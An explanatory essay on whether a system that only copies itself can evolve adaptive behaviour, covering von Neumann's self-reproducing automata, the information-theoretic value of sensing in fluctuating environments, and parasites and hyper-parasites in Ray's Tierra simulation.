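# Can a system whose only drive is to copy itself develop adaptive behaviour?

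## What is a single-drive self-replicator, and what would count as adapting?

A self-replicator is a system that produces copies of itself that can also copy themselves. Bacteria are self-replicators, and so are computer viruses and certain laboratory molecules. Most also do other things. A bacterium, for example, feeds, repairs itself and often swims. A single-drive self-replicator is a system that, at the start, only copies itself. The question is whether such a system would come to sense its surroundings, respond to them and pursue sub-goals that nobody gave it.

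A single-drive self-replicator could be a program of a few dozen instructions in a computer's memory. It measures its own length, finds a free block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and starts the copy running. Both programs then repeat the process. With enough memory, thirty rounds of doubling would yield about a billion copies. Programs much like this have competed in Core War, a game in which two programs fight for control of a simulated computer. Some of the most successful entries filled the memory with copies of themselves, as Schmidgall recounts in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021).

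Every instruction in such a program serves copying. It could come to respond to other things in two ways. A copying mistake could give a descendant slightly different instructions that happen to lead to more copies, so the altered version spreads. Or the program could have been more complex from the start, with making more copies of itself as a goal and the ability to work out how to achieve it. People often confuse these two possibilities, but evidence for one is not strong evidence for the other.

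### Von Neumann's scheme

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the parts of a self-replicator in the late 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He started from a puzzle. A machine that builds another machine seems to need a complete description of the product, plus the equipment to carry the description out, so each generation ought to be simpler than the last. Organisms plainly escape this. In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of loose parts and gave it three components:

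- a constructor, A, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description, much as a device might read one punched tape and punch another just like it;
- a control, C, which first runs A, then runs B, inserts the new description into the new machine and sets it loose.

Given a description of itself, A + B + C produces a second A + B + C that carries the same description and can repeat the process.

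No component can replicate itself alone. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, explains why. A constructor with its own description will build another constructor, but the offspring has no description, so it cannot build a third. The copier duplicates whatever description it receives, but the description plays no active part in the copying.

The scheme works because the machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Because the description is copied this way, it doesn't have to contain a full description of itself, which would make it endless.

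The double use of the description also determines what offspring inherit. In lectures from 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann added a fourth component, D, which can be any other machine. A random change in the description of A, B or C usually makes the next generation sterile, but if the description of D changes, the offspring carries an altered D, still reproduces, and passes the alteration on. Damage to the machine itself is not inherited, because the offspring is built from the description.

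The bare copying program is A + B + C, with component D left empty. A sensor, a motor or a rule about when to copy would each be an example of D. The question about adaptation is whether anything would come to occupy D without a designer, and if so, what.

Even von Neumann's bare constructor had to identify the parts that bumped into it. In Burks's reconstruction, it uses a pair of probes to test whether a part passes on a signal, and a part that does not is probably a girder. The copying program likewise has to check that a block of memory is free. Copying may therefore involve a little sensing from the start, so only abilities that the ancestor lacked should count as new.

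### Who does the copying?

Von Neumann's detailed design needs roughly 200,000 cells on a grid for one machine and its tape, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs. The copying program needs only a few dozen instructions because the computer does most of the copying. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an ordinary file, which multiplies only because the operating system has a copy command. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that a strand of DNA on a glass slide does nothing, and copying starts only when elaborate molecular machinery is present.

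Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, asks how much of the copying process the replicator carries and how much its environment supplies. His example is Tierra, Thomas Ray's 1990s platform for digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer and can mutate and evolve. A Tierra program carries its own copier, B, and anything that might count as D, while the operating system supplies the constructor and the control. DNA carries even less. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, Taylor classes it as an "assisted" reproducer because enzymes unwind the helix and assemble the new strand, whatever the DNA's sequence.

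At one extreme, the object contributes nothing to its own copying. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives the example of red dye spreading through water, which nobody would call a self-replicating organism. Doubrovinski's example is a grid in which any cell next to a 1 becomes a 1. To exclude such cases, he proposes an experimental test in which the object's machinery is removed to see whether its code still multiplies. If it does, the environment was doing the copying.

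Mutation can alter or break whatever the replicator carries, but not what the host supplies. In Tierra, the host supplies the rules that turn instructions into behaviour, so those rules cannot evolve. Taylor concludes that the best seed for a long evolutionary process would leave copying largely to the environment, where mutation could not break it.

### Two readings of "its only objective is to replicate"

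A blind replicator is a self-replicator that copies itself without representing copying, or anything else, as an aim. The short program is a blind replicator because nothing in it stands for the number of copies, and no instruction compares that number with a target. An observer who watches the memory fill up may still say that the program's objective is to replicate, which is a fair summary of what selection favours. Richard Dawkins, who brought the word "replicator" into general use, defined it without mentioning an aim, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The three properties he ascribed to replicators, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity, don't include an aim either.

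A planning replicator is an agent that represents "more copies of me" as its goal and chooses actions by how much it expects them to further that goal. Even with a single drive, such an agent is not minimal, because before it makes its first copy it needs some model of its surroundings, a way to predict what an action will do, and a way to rank the results.

Suppose someone locks half of the computer's memory against writing. A blind program that has no check for locked memory will keep trying to write there. A planning replicator could detect that copies were failing to appear and try elsewhere, within its own lifetime and without leaving any descendants. Blind individuals don't change, so their lineage can improve only through changes in the mix of individuals. Schmidgall makes much the same distinction between unguided improvement through random mutation and selection, and a program that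 would modify itself, observe the outcome and use it to decide what to change next.

The two cases require different evidence. We can learn little about what a planner would do from a lineage of blind programs that evolves to avoid locked memory, and nothing about the power of selection from a planner that finds its way around the lock.

### Why a perfect copier never adapts

A blind replicator that starts with no responses of its own depends on natural selection to adapt. Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when individuals differ (variation), offspring tend to share their parents' differences (inheritance), and those differences affect how many copies an individual leaves (unequal copying).

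The arithmetic is short. Call the rate at which a variant leaves copies in a given environment its fitness, w. If the variant makes up a share p of the population, and the average fitness of the whole population is W, then its share after one round is

p′ = p × w / W

Suppose one program in a million has a mutation that makes it leave 2.2 copies per round while the others leave 2. The ratio of mutants to the rest then grows by a tenth each round, and mutants make up half the population after about 145 rounds without any program having to aim at anything.

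If a replicator copies itself perfectly, the population contains only one variant. Its share is 1 and its fitness is the average fitness, so p′ equals p in every generation. The population can keep doubling while there is room, but the millionth generation will be identical to the first. Some copies will do better because they happened to land beside free memory, but their offspring do not inherit that luck because it is not in the code. A change in conditions that breaks the copying routine will break it in every copy.

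A well-known example from artificial life is a loop-shaped pattern that Christopher Langton built in 1984. It reproduces itself in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rules. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, count Langton's loops as self-replicating because the offspring are exact copies, but hold that they fall short of von Neumann's standard, which also requires heritable mutation. Von Neumann set that standard partly to rule out growing crystals. In 1999 Sayama published a variant, the evoloop, with rules robust enough for loops to survive collisions. The collisions altered the loops' genes, the survivors passed on the changes, and the loops that reproduced faster and survived better took over. The rules contain no randomness, so the same starting pattern always produces the same evolutionary history,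 which shows that variation need not come from chance.

Sayama and Nehaniv add two further conditions, finite lifetimes and limited space or resources. The slower programs in the arithmetic above keep multiplying even as their share shrinks, so they disappear only if programs also die and space or resources are limited.

Inheritance and variation are also not enough for adaptation, a problem Taylor sees in his own proposal. If the environment copies every variant equally well, selection can act only if the variants differ in something else that affects their numbers, such as how long they last or whether they speed up a useful chemical reaction.

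Meeting all three conditions does not guarantee much adaptation. Nils Barricelli, who ran the first experiments in computer evolution in 1953, began on graph paper with a strip of squares containing whole numbers. At each step, a number n copied itself n squares along, and when two numbers landed on the same square, a different number appeared there. So the numbers reproduced, mutated and competed for room. The population settled into a state that suited its conditions and then stopped evolving. *From Idea to Reality* quotes Barricelli's complaint that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". They lacked evolvability, the capacity of a replicator's descendants to improve or gain new abilities through inherited change. Von Neumann's machines have more of it in principle, because component D can be anything that a description can specify.

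### Four steps of adaptation

"Adapting" covers achievements of very different difficulty. It helps to separate four of them, here with the short copying program as the example.

| Step | What a descendant might do | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying faster | It has lost two needless instructions and finishes each copy sooner | It outgrows the ancestor in the same surroundings |
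| 2. Inheriting a new fixed trait | It always writes its copies to a distant part of memory, away from the crowd | The trait appears whatever the surroundings, and fitness drops without it |
| 3. Responding to a cue within a lifetime | It checks the neighbouring block, copies nearby if the block is empty and far away if it is full | Identical individuals behave differently under different cues, and the difference pays |
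| 4. Learning from experience | It keeps a tally of where earlier copies survived and writes there more often | The same cue produces different behaviour after different experiences, and the difference pays |

The first two steps are evolved adaptations, which are inherited traits that spread because they raised fitness. The third is an adaptive response, which is a change in an individual's behaviour that is triggered by a cue during its lifetime and raises its fitness. The ability to respond may itself be an evolved adaptation. In learning, experience also changes the link between cue and behaviour.

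Schmidgall's own experiment is a clear example of the first step. He wrote a program that trains a small neural network to reproduce the program's code, then runs the result. While the copies were exact, nothing could evolve. He then let each program leave two offspring with mutated settings and capped the population at 16. Over 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41. Schmidgall says the basic behaviour stayed the same throughout, so the programs only got faster at copying.

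The second and third steps are easy to confuse. When memory fills up, variants that suit crowded conditions may replace those that suit empty ones, so the population appears to respond to crowding even though no individual has. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to move a single individual, or identical copies of it, from one condition to the other and see whether its behaviour changes.

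Fitness is relative to an environment, so every entry in the table is too. Von Neumann remarked in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad without specifying the environment it operates in. For example, writing copies far away helps a replicator in a crowded memory, but wastes time in an empty one if distant writing is slow.

Sub-goals divide along the same line as replicators. A functional sub-goal is something that an evolved trait reliably brings about because it helped ancestors copy themselves. For a bacterium that swims towards sugar, finding food is a functional sub-goal, though philosophers disagree about whether it should be called a "goal". A planned sub-goal is an aim that an agent adopts because it reasons that the aim serves its final goal. A planning replicator might work out that it needs a second computer, that computers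 cost money, and that it should therefore earn some. If it were offered a free computer, it would immediately lose that reason to earn money. Bacteria don't seek food because of such reasoning, and if food stopped limiting their copying, they would keep swimming towards sugar until selection changed the behaviour.

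## When does selection for copying favour sensing the environment?

A sensor spreads through a population of blind replicators if variants with it leave more copies than variants without it. This happens when responding to the environment adds more copies than carrying the sensor takes away. Theorists can calculate both numbers in simple cases, using mathematics that engineers first developed for communication lines and gambling.

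### How quickly a small advantage spreads

The previous section counted copies in rounds. When individuals copy at different times, it is easier to use a growth rate. A variant with growth rate r multiplies by e^(r × t) over a time t, where e is the constant 2.718. If a new variant has growth rate r + d, the ratio R of new to old individuals changes as

R(t) = R(0) × e^(d × t)

The shared rate r cancels, so the growth rate of R depends only on the advantage d. Suppose d is 0.05 per time unit and one individual in 1,000 carries the new variant. R(0) is then 1/999, and the two variants are equally common after ln(999)/0.05, or about 138 time units, where ln is the natural logarithm. If only one in a million carries it at the start, this takes about 276 time units, twice as long.

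A sensor that adds g to the growth rate but subtracts c through its upkeep has d = g − c. If the sensor adds nothing, any variant that loses it grows faster by c. When c is 0.05, such a variant goes from one individual in 1,000 to half the population in the same 138 time units.

### What a sensor costs

A replicator with a sensor has to copy the sensor too. If an 80-instruction program copies itself one instruction at a time, adding a 20-instruction sensor makes each copy take 25% longer and lowers the growth rate by a fifth. Running the sensor takes more time, and a cell also has to use material and energy to build one.

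Extra length also means more copying errors. If a program or gene has L sites (instructions or letters) and the chance of an error at each site is u, the chance that a copy contains no errors is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−u × L) when u is small. With u at 0.01, about 45% of copies of the 80-instruction program contain no errors, compared with 37% for the 100-instruction version.

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that errors put a ceiling on length. Suppose one sequence copies itself s times as fast as its mutants. Only a fraction e^(−u × L) of its copies are perfect, so its effective advantage is s × e^(−u × L). If that falls below 1, the mutants crowd it out. The sequence persists only if

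L < ln(s) / u

With s at 10 and u at 0.01, the length limit is about 230 sites. The error threshold expresses the same limit in terms of u, as the copying-error rate above which selection can no longer preserve a sequence of a given length. A 220-site replicator that gained a 20-site sensor would exceed the limit unless the sensor raised s from 10 to more than 11. Halving the error rate would double the permitted length, but more accurate copying usually needs extra machinery, which the replicator also has to copy.

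The formula is rough because it treats every mutant as equally slow and every site as essential. Many real sequences contain sites where a change does no harm, and those do not count towards L. In *Is information a selectable trait?*, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) ran populations of a 100-instruction program in Avida, a platform for digital organisms. About 15 of the instructions did the copying and the rest did nothing. At their error rate of 0.015 per instruction, only about 22% of copies would be perfect, but about 80% would inherit an undamaged copying routine.

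In another experiment, Mirmomeni and colleagues let program length vary. Avida gives longer programs proportionally more processing time, so there was no direct penalty for length, but longer programs were still exposed to more harmful mutations. The programs first became shorter, even though the settings inserted instructions ten times as often as they deleted them. Later they sometimes grew longer because new functions needed room. Over the whole run, selection on length was weak. Self-copying RNA molecules have shrunk much further in the test tube, where longer sequences also take longer to copy.

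### A world with two states

In one simple model, the world is in state A or state B in each generation, and both are equally likely whatever the previous state was. Each individual is type A or type B for life. It leaves four copies if its type matches the state and none if it does not, and the whole population faces the same state. Bergstrom and Lachmann use a model of this kind in *The fitness value of information* for annual organisms that commit to one form early in development.

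If a lineage produces only type A, it quadruples whenever A occurs and dies out the first time B occurs. Its chance of lasting ten generations is 1 in 1,024.

A bet-hedger produces varied offspring without sensing anything, so that some suit whatever environment comes. If half its offspring are type A and half type B, half die in each generation and the other half leave four copies each. The lineage doubles each generation, so one founder has 1,024 descendants after ten generations.

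This difference doesn't show up in the average number of descendants. A specialist lineage that lasts ten generations has 1,048,576 descendants, but its chance of lasting that long is 1 in 1,024, so the average is 1,024, the same as the hedger's certain total. By then, nearly all the specialist lineages are extinct. Long-run success depends on the geometric mean of the growth factors, which over n generations is the nth root of their product, so it is zero if the growth factor in any generation is zero.

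For a lineage in which a share q of offspring are type A, the growth factor is 4q in state A and 4(1 − q) in state B. Each state comes up half the time, so long-run growth per generation is

G = (4q)^½ × (4(1 − q))^½

G is highest at q = ½, where it equals 2. A 70/30 split gives only 1.83, and a specialist gives zero.

Now add a cue that arrives before individuals commit to a type. If it is always right, a lineage that follows it grows 4-fold. Suppose instead that it is right 90% of the time, and that when it is wrong, it is wrong for everyone. A lineage that follows it completely will quadruple for a while, nine generations on average, and then die out at the first false cue. It does better to let a share h of its offspring follow the cue while the rest go against it:

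G = (4h)^0.9 × (4(1 − h))^0.1

The best value of h is 0.9. The lineage then grows 3.6-fold when the cue is right and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when the cue is wrong, so its geometric mean growth is 3.6^0.9 × 0.4^0.1, or about 2.89-fold per generation.

If the sensor reduces the number of copies by a fraction c, it beats bet-hedging only while 2.89 × (1 − c) is greater than 2, so c must stay under about 31%. Bergstrom and Lachmann define the fitness value of information in this way, as the greatest loss of fitness at which selection would still favour getting the information.

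### Why the gain equals the information in the cue

In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the uncertainty about a state is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two states, log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely states have 1 bit of uncertainty. After a cue that is right 90% of the time, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.47 bits remain. The cue therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the state. Shannon's name for this quantity is mutual information.

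The same terms appear in the growth calculation. Taking base-2 logarithms of the formula for the 90% sensor gives

log₂ G = log₂ 4 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 2 − 0.47 = 1.53

Without a cue, the bet-hedger's log₂ G is 2 − 1 = 1, which is 0.53 lower than with the cue. The 2 comes from the number of copies that a matching type leaves and is the same in both cases, so the difference is exactly the information in the cue, measured in bits. Each bit of information doubles the growth per generation.

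| How often the cue is right | Best split of offspring | Growth per generation | Information in the cue | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50/50 | 2.00 | 0 bits | 0% |
| 60% | 60/40 | 2.04 | 0.03 bits | 2% |
| 75% | 75/25 | 2.28 | 0.19 bits | 12% |
| 90% | 90/10 | 2.89 | 0.53 bits | 31% |
| 100% | 100/0 | 4.00 | 1 bit | 50% |

Unreliable cues add very little to growth. If a cue is right 60% of the time, selection favours a sensor for it only if the sensor reduces growth by less than about 2%.

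John Kelly found this relation in 1956 for a gambler who reinvests all their winnings at the races. In *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, Rivoire and Leibler (2010) compare the population to the gambler's capital, the types to the horses and the copies to the winnings. The best split matches the probabilities of the states, whatever the payoffs. If a match in state B left 40 copies rather than 4, an even split would still be best.

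Unlike the gambler, blind replicators do not have to work out the odds. Lineages with different inherited splits grow at different rates, and the one whose split is closest to the odds takes over. No individual needs to represent the winning split, which Rivoire and Leibler describe as information about the environment that the whole population holds in common.

### What changes when the assumptions do

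The match between growth and information depends on three assumptions that Rivoire and Leibler list, and few real replicators meet all three. The assumptions are that only individuals perfectly matched to their environment survive, that all individuals receive the same cue, and that they inherit no information about earlier environments.

Sensing is less valuable when the wrong type can survive. If the wrong type leaves one copy instead of none, the half-and-half hedger grows 2.5-fold, and a perfect sensor is worth at most 37.5% of growth rather than 50%. If the wrong type leaves three copies, the figure drops to 12.5%. Hedging can also lose its advantage. If state A comes up in nine generations out of ten and the wrong type leaves one copy, a lineage that produces only type A grows 3.48-fold, no mixture does better, and a perfect sensor is worth at most 13% of growth. Bergstrom and Lachmann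 found the same pattern, with bet-hedging favoured only in a middle range of odds. In all their cases, the fitness value of a cue was no greater than the uncertainty of the environment.

Sensing is more valuable when each replicator senses the state for itself. Suppose each one errs independently 10% of the time. If all follow their own cues, 90% of the population matches the state in every generation, and growth is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6-fold. The sensor is as reliable as before but is now worth up to 44% of growth, because its errors never affect the whole population at once. The gain is 0.85 bits, more than the 0.53 bits of information that any one individual receives.

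Rivoire and Leibler proved that this is true in general if the other two assumptions hold. The gain is at least the information one individual perceives and at most the information in the signal available to the whole population. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, likewise found that the average fitness gain from an individually sensed signal exceeds the signal's information content. They attribute the extra gain to selection of the individuals that happened to receive a better signal.

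An unreliable sensor can even serve as a way of hedging. *When Unreliable Cues Are Good Enough* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2013) gives the example of desert plants whose seeds either germinate or lie dormant. Severe drought follows 20% of rainy germination seasons and 60% of dry ones. If every seed receives the same cue, the best strategy is for 80% of seeds to germinate after a rainy season and 40% after a dry one.

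Now suppose that the rain is patchy, so 20% of seeds stay dry in a rainy season and 40% get wet in a dry one. If every wet seed germinates and no dry seed does, 80% of seeds germinate in a rainy season and 40% in a dry one, the same proportions as before. Only two-thirds of the wet seeds will escape drought, and half of the dry ones would have escaped it if they had germinated. The lineage still does as well as it would with accurate individual cues and carefully tuned random germination, even though the response looks crude for any single seed. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues call the example contrived, but it shows that a simple response to a noisy cue can be the best one.

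### Environments that stay the same, last a long time or change too fast

If the environment never changes, there is no uncertainty for a cue to reduce, so a sensor uses resources without any benefit. *Evolution of Robustness and Plasticity under Environmental Fluctuation* (Kaneko, 2012) describes a more general loss of responsiveness in simulated gene networks. As the networks evolve under a single fixed condition, their outputs vary less and less, and they lose some of their potential to adapt to a new one. Bacteria that live in stable surroundings have also lost sensors.

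Sensors are less valuable in long-lasting environments because an individual's inherited type already carries some of the same information. In the two-state world, everyone alive matches the last state, since the others left no copies. If each state carries over to the next generation 90% of the time, an individual that gives 90% of its offspring its own type does as well as one with a cue that is right 90% of the time. Its lineage grows 2.89-fold per generation without sensing anything. A perfect sensor would raise this to 4-fold, so selection favours it only if it reduces the number of offspring by less than 28%. If states carry over 99% of the time, inheritance alone gives 3.78-fold growth, and that limit falls to about 5%.

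Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler published a continuous-time version of this comparison in 2005. Draghi (2023), in *Bet-hedging via dispersal aids the evolution of plastic responses to unreliable cues*, cites it for the point that hedging should win when sensing is costly. In their model, individuals can switch type during their lives, either at random or in response to a sensor. The best random switching rate follows the statistics of the environment, so types should switch rarely if the environment does. When all environments last equally long on average and differ in the same way, a sensor beats the best random switching if

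c < (1/τ) × [1 + ln(Δ × τ / 2) − ln(1 + Δ/h) + E]

Here c is the growth rate lost to the sensor, τ is the average time an environment lasts, and Δ is the difference in growth rate between the right type and a wrong one. Sensing individuals switch at rate h after the environment changes, and E is the uncertainty about which environment comes next, in natural-logarithm units.

Suppose that Δ and h are both 1 per hour and that two environments alternate, so that E is zero. If environments last 10 hours on average, a sensor is worthwhile if it lowers the growth rate by less than about 0.19 per hour. At 100 hours the limit is about 0.04, and at 1,000 hours it is about 0.007. The limit falls because the sensor helps only around a change but slows growth all the time. The limit is higher when the environment is less predictable. With four environments in random order, it rises from 0.19 to 0.30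 in the 10-hour case.

The formula assumes that the population has time to settle into a new mix of types before the environment changes again, so it does not cover very rapid changes. Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues simulated such changes in *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025). When the environment switched much faster than the population could adjust, the mix of types carried little information about the current state, and that information added little to fitness. Even a perfect sensor provides no benefit if its response comes one generation late and each generation's state is independent of the last.

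Without a usable cue, a lineage in the two-state world can do no better than bet-hedging. According to Draghi's summary, the theory predicts hedging when sensing is burdensome, too slow or unreliable, and a mixture of hedging and sensing when the environment is partly predictable.

### Why the first sensor may fail

These thresholds all compare the best use of a cue with the best strategy that ignores it. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* cites a theorem that free information never lowers an organism's reproductive value, but objects that real information is never free and concludes that organisms may do better not to collect it. However, even a free cue can be harmful if the first mutant to use it responds too strongly.

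Suppose the right type leaves four copies, the wrong type leaves one, and a shared cue is right 60% of the time. A lineage that splits its offspring evenly between the two types grows 2.5-fold. If two-thirds of the offspring follow the cue and the rest become the opposite type, the lineage grows 2.55-fold. But a mutant whose offspring all follow the cue grows only 4^0.6, or 2.30-fold, so selection removes it even though the cue is informative and the sensor itself doesn't reduce copying.

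Draghi modelled this barrier. Responding to an informative cue can be harmful when a whole generation makes the same mistakes, and the first mutants to respond may well rely on only moderately reliable cues. He found that dispersal can overcome the barrier, because when offspring spread across several local populations, a false cue in one place need not harm relatives elsewhere. Dispersal, a bet-hedging trait, can therefore make it easier for sensing to evolve later. The break-even figures above are also not enough to predict that a sensor will appear, because a mutation must first produce a workable response.

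### Beyond the two-state calculation

In the two-state world, each bit of information doubles growth. If the wrong type survives but grows more slowly, additional information can bring smaller gains. Chatterjee and colleagues measured the gain against an otherwise identical population whose mix of types was unrelated to the environment. In their symmetric model, a population in which 75% of individuals match the environment gets half of the greatest possible gain from only 0.19 bits. At 90%, it gets four-fifths from 0.53 bits, and the last fifth takes almost as much information again. They left out the resources needed to acquire information, which would make the last improvements even less worthwhile.

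Some of this information arises without any sensing. The type suited to the current environment grows faster and becomes more common, so the mix of types changes with the environment through selection alone. Information and fitness also do not always rise together. When Chatterjee and colleagues modelled cells that could go dormant to survive an antibiotic, the information kept rising as the death rate among growing cells increased. The fitness gain also rose at first, but fell once about half the population was dormant.

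*From bit to it* reports similar diminishing returns in a model of a cell's whole metabolic network. Because the cell had imperfect information about how much glucose was available, it grew more slowly than it could have. Each additional bit of information halved this shortfall in growth.

These results come from models. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review, suggests that researchers could measure the fitness value of information in living or synthetic systems with chemostats, vessels that use a continuous flow of nutrients to control conditions. Researchers have already measured a related quantity in digital organisms, the information a genome holds about its environment.

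Researchers can estimate how much of a program matters for success in its environment by replacing the instruction at each site with every alternative and counting how many versions still work. A site holds a full unit of information if only one instruction works there, and none if every instruction does. The estimate is the total over all sites. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) tracked this total in a population of 3,600 programs in Avida. It rose by about six instructions' worth over 203 generations that included one major improvement. They argue that in a large asexual population, with a fixed environment and a fixed program length, the total can only increase, because selection removes mutations that destroy useful information.

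Mirmomeni and colleagues tested whether selection really acts on this information. They ran 400 programs for 14,000 generations and gave extra processing time to any that performed certain logical operations. They then applied the Price equation, which divides the change in an average trait into two parts:

W × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and W is the average of w. The first term is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait between parent and offspring, weighted by the number of offspring.

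For information, the first part was positive because programs with more information left more offspring, and the second was negative because mutations kept destroying some of that information. The gap between the two parts was wide, which indicates strong selection. The gap was small for program length and absent for a neutral marker based on two instructions that do nothing.

The experiment supports a strong link between fitness and inherited information in a fixed environment, but it does not test whether programs would evolve to respond to a cue. Mirmomeni and colleagues expect the measured information to drop after an abrupt change in the environment, because instructions that suited the old conditions may not suit the new ones. Selection would then need further generations to replace the lost information, unless some programs could already detect the change and respond.

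## What did self-copying programs evolve when faster copying was all that paid?

In surroundings that never change, a sensor uses resources and brings no benefit, so in theory selection should do little for a blind replicator except make it copy faster. Experimenters have tested this since 1990 by letting self-copying programs mutate and compete inside simulated computers. The programs did become faster, in one case nearly six times as fast. In Tierra, one of these simulations, they also began to exploit each other, because each program's surroundings included other programs, which kept changing.

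### The ancestor in Tierra

Ray started Tierra with one program of 80 instructions, which he had written to debug the simulator (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). He gave it no function except copying, so von Neumann's component D was empty.

Programs in Tierra refer to places in memory by markers, which are short patterns of 0s and 1s within the programs, rather than by number. When a program looks up a marker, the system searches for the nearest match. The ancestor calculates its length by finding the markers at its beginning and end and subtracting one address from the other. It then goes through the same cycle as the short copying program described earlier, using a copying routine that has its own marker. Each finished copy gets its own processor.

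The first copy takes 839 processor steps. Later copies take 813, because the program does not measure itself again.

The memory holds about 60,000 instructions. A program can write only to its own block and the block it is filling, but it can read and run other programs' code. The system gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. Equal slices favour short programs, which finish a copy sooner, while slices proportional to length favour neither short nor long ones. Once memory is 80% full, the system starts removing programs. Older programs generally go first, but those that cause errors move up the queue. The system also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, which supplies the variation.

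A variant could therefore leave more copies by copying faster or by causing fewer errors and lasting longer. Ray built in no other reward.

### Parasites and resistant hosts

The ancestor marks its copying routine with 1100 and its end with 1110, so a single flipped bit can turn the first marker into the second. A program with this mutation finds the false end marker first, calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. The offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. But it still searches for the 1100 marker, and if an intact program lies within the search range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, it finds the marker there and copies itself by running its neighbour's routine.

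Ray called these programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million processor steps of a run. A parasite has lost von Neumann's copier, B, and must use one it finds in its surroundings. This does not damage the host. The parasite has little more than half as much code to copy, so it reproduces faster than its host when both get equal slices of processor time. Parasites cannot replace their hosts entirely, because when hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copying routine. Their calls then fail, and the errors hasten their removal. The hosts recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

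Some hosts evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs of a particular 79-instruction type, the parasites multiplied a little and then disappeared. They persisted indefinitely when the ancestor was the host. Programs of 79 instructions dominated some runs for long periods while new parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. Eventually a 51-instruction descendant of the original parasite got past the resistance, but none of the 14 other 51-instruction types Ray tested could.

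Another type, the hyper-parasite, takes processor time from parasites. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine does not return control to the parasite. After every copy, the hyper-parasite's code measures itself again and loads its own position and length into the processor running it, so the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, classes this as energy parasitism, in contrast to the informational parasitism of programs that only borrow code.

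Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving populations of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Later, 27-instruction programs spread by sitting between these neighbours and capturing their processors as control passed from one to the other.

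The ancestor contained no instruction for gaining extra processor time, but the hyper-parasite reliably gains it, and the trait spread because it led to more copies. Capturing processors is therefore a functional sub-goal that no designer supplied.

Ray's examples reach step 2 of the four steps of adaptation, a new fixed trait, but do not establish step 3, a response to a cue. The parasite depends on searching its surroundings, but it inherited that search from the ancestor, and the system carries it out. The hyper-parasite measures itself after every copy, whether or not a parasite is present. To test resistance, Ray compared how many copies each type left, but did not examine whether a resistant program acts differently when a parasite is near.

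A rough calculation suggests that a detector for parasites might not help the hyper-parasite copy itself faster. With a detector, the hyper-parasite could save time by measuring itself again only after a parasite had used its code. The ancestor takes about 26 processor steps to measure itself and about 10 to copy one instruction. If the hyper-parasite's times are similar, copying a detector of three or more instructions would take longer than the time it saved.

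### Why other replicators are an environment worth responding to

The physical surroundings in Tierra are almost uniform. Every block of memory is equivalent and the system allocates processor time by a fixed rule, so there is little for a program to detect. Ray argues that at first only the efficiency of the copying routine affected fitness. Once some programs exploited others, fitness also depended on which programs were nearby.

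This creates the uncertainty that makes information valuable. A program benefits from dropping its copying routine if a host is within range, but the loss is fatal if none is. Resistance to parasites matters when they are common and may be a waste when they are rare. These conditions vary from place to place and over time, partly because the other programs are evolving too. A host can evolve resistance to a parasite, and the parasite can then evolve a way around it, whereas empty memory does not evolve in response to a program that gets better at using it. Ray expected such interactions to keep increasing complexity and diversity.

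Ray tested the effect of parasites on diversity with mutation switched off, so that the programs could compete but not evolve. He started with hosts of 20 different lengths, and after 30 million processor steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite. Ray compares the parasite to a keystone species, which allows many others to persist. He reports only this one comparison, and it shows that parasites can preserve existing variety, but not that they create new abilities.

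### The limits of faster copying

Under settings that favoured short programs, programs evolved to copy themselves much faster. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a descendant with just 22 instructions that still copies itself without help. Its first copy takes 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for its ancestor, which makes it 5.75 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from the program being 3.6 times shorter. The rest comes from a more efficient routine, which reduces the total from about 10.5 steps per instruction to 6.6.

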